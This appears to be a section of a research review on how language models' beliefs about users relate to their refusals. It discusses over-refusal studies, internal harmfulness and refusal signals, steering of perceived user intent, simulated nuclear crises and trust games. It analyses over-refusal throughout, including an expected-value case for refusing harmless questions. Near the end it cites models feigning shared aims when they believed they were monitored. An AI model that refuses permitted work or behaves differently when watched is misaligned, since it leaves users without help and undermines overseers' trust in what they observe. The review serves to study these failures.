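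The best test of whether safety training changes a model's view of people would compare the model before and after that training. Wu and Shi also ran the earlier, pre-trained version of Gemma, and its internal readings for intent to harm were between −0.40 and −0.31. The final model's readings were, if anything, slightly higher, so there is no sign that later training removed an earlier suspicion. But the pre-trained version needed a different prompt with example ratings, and its ratings barely differed between texts that stated different motives, so this comparison can't show whether training increased suspicion.

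All of this evidence comes from stories about whistleblowers and concerns the motives of a third party, who may be easier to excuse than a user asking for something dangerous. Wu and Shi could probe only one model. They also asked the models to answer as simulated people, and those answers may differ from the models' own judgments. The ratings had no consequences, so the experiment can't show whether a model would infer more malice if misjudging someone could do harm.

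### Refusing a request that the model judges harmless

Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests, a fault called *over-refusal*. It might come from a false belief that the request is harmful or that the user has bad intentions. It might also come from a cautious policy under which the model refuses some requests even when its beliefs are accurate.

Suppose 2% of the people who ask how a lock works are burglars, and a good answer is worth 1 if the person is honest and −100 if the person is a burglar. Answering then has an expected value of 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so a model that maximizes expected value refuses, even though it assigns a 98% probability to the user being honest. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of what a model believes about the user, just as going alone is weak evidence of what the courier agent believes.

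In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one pattern of activity inside models that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model will refuse. They report in their online summary, which has the same title, that a model may internally judge a request to be harmless and still refuse it.

When a model refused a harmless request, its internal state at the end of the request was closer to its state for other harmless requests than to its state for harmful ones. Just before the model began its answer, its state was closer to its state for harmful requests that it refused. In these cases, the model seems to have classified the request correctly and then refused anyway, as a cautious policy would.

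Zhao and colleagues also tested whether each pattern affects what a model says about harm. They told a model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked it whether this could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. The model normally answered "No". Strengthening the harmfulness pattern changed the answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal pattern left it at "No".

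This second result, the answer "No" in the cake example, is poor evidence that the model's judgement stayed the same. A reader of the online summary pointed out that models also use words like "No" to refuse, and the researchers agreed that the refusal pattern may mainly promote such words. In slides about the work, Zhao and colleagues show that strengthening this pattern makes the model answer "No" even when the user wants to make a bomb, which can't be a sincere judgement that bombs are harmless. The comparison of internal states doesn't have this problem.

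Another of their findings resembles a payoff test, because the reward for acting on a judgement changed while the judgement stayed roughly fixed. Further training that rewarded models for accepting harmful requests changed what the models did but had little effect on their internal measure of harmfulness. This training made the models less cautious, so the result would bear more directly on over-refusal if training that made models more cautious also had little effect on their judgement.

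*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports on OLMo-3, an open model with published versions from many stages of training. The model learned to tell moral from neutral content early, while it was still training on general text. Later training shifted how it represented this content but didn't rebuild that representation. The mechanism for refusing formed mostly during the later training. This is some evidence that training for caution added a new decision, whether to refuse, to a moral understanding the model already had.

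Reblitz-Richardson's results also show that the separation is limited. In OLMo-3, refusal was largely independent of broader moral judgement but depended on a signal that the request was harmful, so the model could still refuse a harmless request if that signal was wrong. The pattern differed between model families, and in Llama, refusal appeared to draw on moral content more broadly.

Over-refusal isn't necessarily prudent even when it doesn't come from a false belief. A model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program out of habit, because it has learned to react to the word, without weighing what could go wrong. A designer can use the model's judgement to catch such mistakes. Zhao and colleagues built a safety filter from the internal measure of harmfulness, and it performed about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically for this job.

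### When refusal depends on who is asking

A model can respond warily to a harmless request because of who seems to be asking. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), Holmov, Huang and colleagues studied what models infer about their users. They had three open models answer multiple-choice questions about the user in each of about 58,000 conversations and prompts. The questions covered 13 attributes, including gender, income, mood and whether the user's intentions were good. They then learned a compact summary of these inferences that they could read from a model's internal state and change.

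In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's internal estimate of the user's intent predicted with 88% accuracy whether it would refuse a request. To check that this estimate was a cause of refusal, Holmov and colleagues changed only the estimate, from hostile to benign, and kept a set of harmful requests the same. The refusal rate fell from 98% to 62%. Changing the model's belief about the user's gender had about as much effect as a random change of the same size.

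A model's belief about its user can therefore affect how cautious it is, and a false belief that a user is hostile could plausibly cause over-refusal. But Holmov and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about users who had made harmful requests, for whom suspicion was reasonable, so they didn't show that models hold false beliefs about users whose harmless requests they refuse. Most of the refusals remained after the change, so the request itself, or a fixed policy about such requests, must account for much of the caution.

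The change may have affected more than perceived intent, because the models represented good intentions in almost the same way as a friendly style, trust in AI and tolerance of its errors. They may have refused less partly because they represented the user as friendly or trusting.

Holmov and colleagues found that the average user representation in each of the three models corresponded to a person with benign intent, with a probe confidence of 0.98. This number measures how clearly the average representation falls on the benign side, not the share of users the models expect to be honest, and it depends on the conversations the researchers used. Still, the result fits Wu and Shi's finding that models infer little malice unless something suggests it.

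A model can also act less cautiously than its beliefs warrant. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. When a model gave an unsafe answer to an ambiguous prompt, they showed it the prompt again, without its answer, and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Sometimes the model chose an unrestricted answer, which suggests that it hadn't recognized the risk. In other cases it chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it could recognize the risk but hadn't acted on it. Both failures were common among the 20 models tested, and the second was especially common in GPT-5.4.

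The same work gives another reason not to infer beliefs from single responses. Uppaal and colleagues worded each ambiguous request five ways. On average, models answered all five versions safely in 53% of cases and all five unsafely in 21%. In 25%, they gave some safe and some unsafe answers, although the meaning hadn't changed. If a model's view of the user were the only cause, that view would have to be very unstable.

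A tester could separate a model's beliefs about users from its policy on refusals more clearly by raising only the penalty the model faces for a harmful answer. The tester would ask the model how likely it is that a particular user means harm, before and after the change, and see whether that estimate rises or only the refusal rate does.

### Forecasting an opponent's next move

Some experiments ask models for a forecast before they act, so researchers don't have to infer it from the models' behaviour. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action before choosing its own. The two sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's choice.

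The actions ranged from surrender to nuclear war, and Payne gave each a score that the models didn't see. A full-scale conventional assault scored 80, announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, a limited nuclear strike scored 450, and all-out nuclear war scored 1,000. The table compares the models' forecasts with what their opponents did.

| Model | Average size of error | Average bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
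|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 underestimated hostility, Gemini overestimated it, and Claude's errors nearly cancelled out, so the models had no common tendency to overestimate it.

GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in games without a deadline, where its actions averaged 78 points, compared with 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini. Payne suspects that training on human feedback taught it to avoid escalation, though he can't confirm this from outside the company. If that training had also made it expect the worst from others, its forecasts should have been too high. Payne suggests that it instead projected its own restraint onto its opponents.

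However, restraint isn't the same as worst-case planning, since a planner that expected an attack might strike first. Payne thinks Gemini's high forecasts may help explain its aggression. With only three models, the link between forecasts and behaviour could easily be a coincidence.

The average biases also hide important errors. Gemini overestimated its opponents on average, but it twice predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back just before GPT-5.2 launched its most extreme attacks. In one of those games, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional effort, worth 100 points. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign worth 725, which a simulated accident then turned into all-out war. Such accidents could make any forecast of an opponent's intentions look too low. The models also faced different mixes of opponents and scenarios, which may explain part of the difference between them.

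The games with deadlines come closest to testing a change of payoffs. When a game had a fixed end and GPT-5.2 faced certain defeat, its average action rose from 78 points to 200. In one such game, its reasoning included a warning that the pressure could push its assessments towards "worst-case interpretations". But these games can't isolate the effect of payoffs on predictions, because the opponent faced the same deadline and a good forecaster should have expected it to behave differently too.

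*Social Priors* (2026) measures a model's forecasts separately from its choices in a calmer setting. A model has $10 and can send any whole number of dollars to another player. The amount triples, and the other player can return some of it. The researchers also asked how much the model would expect back if it sent the full $10. They compared versions of the same model after "prosocial" and "antisocial" training.

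In the main experiment, the prosocial versions expected more money back and sent more to strangers, as we would expect if the training had changed the models' view of others and they had acted on it. OLMo's antisocial version, however, sent a stranger less but expected slightly more back, $13.20 instead of $12.60. It sent $1.10 on average, compared with $3.40 for the prosocial version and $2.30 for the original model.

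An agent that maximized its expected money would send the full $10 if it expected $13.20 in return. OLMo's antisocial version sent only $1.10 despite an optimistic forecast, so its distrustful behaviour didn't come from a low estimate of the return. It may have been avoiding risk, or imitating an unfriendly person without working out the payoff. In either case, inferring its forecast from the amount it sent would have given a badly wrong answer.

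### Mistaking ordinary use for a test

A model may also wrongly suspect that an ordinary conversation is a test, because developers often test models with invented users and staged temptations. Reblitz-Richardson cites earlier work in which models pretended to share their developers' aims when they inferred that someone was monitoring them. A model's belief about being watched can therefore change its behaviour, whether or not the belief is true.

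The error could come entirely from a bad prior. Suppose 1% of a model's real conversations are tests, and some odd detail is 20 times as likely to appear in a test as in ordinary use. Given that detail, the probability of a test is about 17%. If half the model's training conversations were tests and it still uses that rate as its prior, its estimate will be about 95%. This is the same kind of mistake as expecting sabotage from every partner after training with a saboteur. It isn't a leak, because the payoffs don't affect the estimate.

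A model that mistakes an ordinary conversation for a test might become more or less cautious. It might refuse more in order to look safe, or take a risk because it believes that no real person can be harmed. To measure this error, a developer would need to ask the model how likely it is that it is being tested, both in tests and in conversations known to be ordinary, and compare its stated probabilities with how often it was right. If the developer asked only during tests, a model that always suspects a test would appear accurate.
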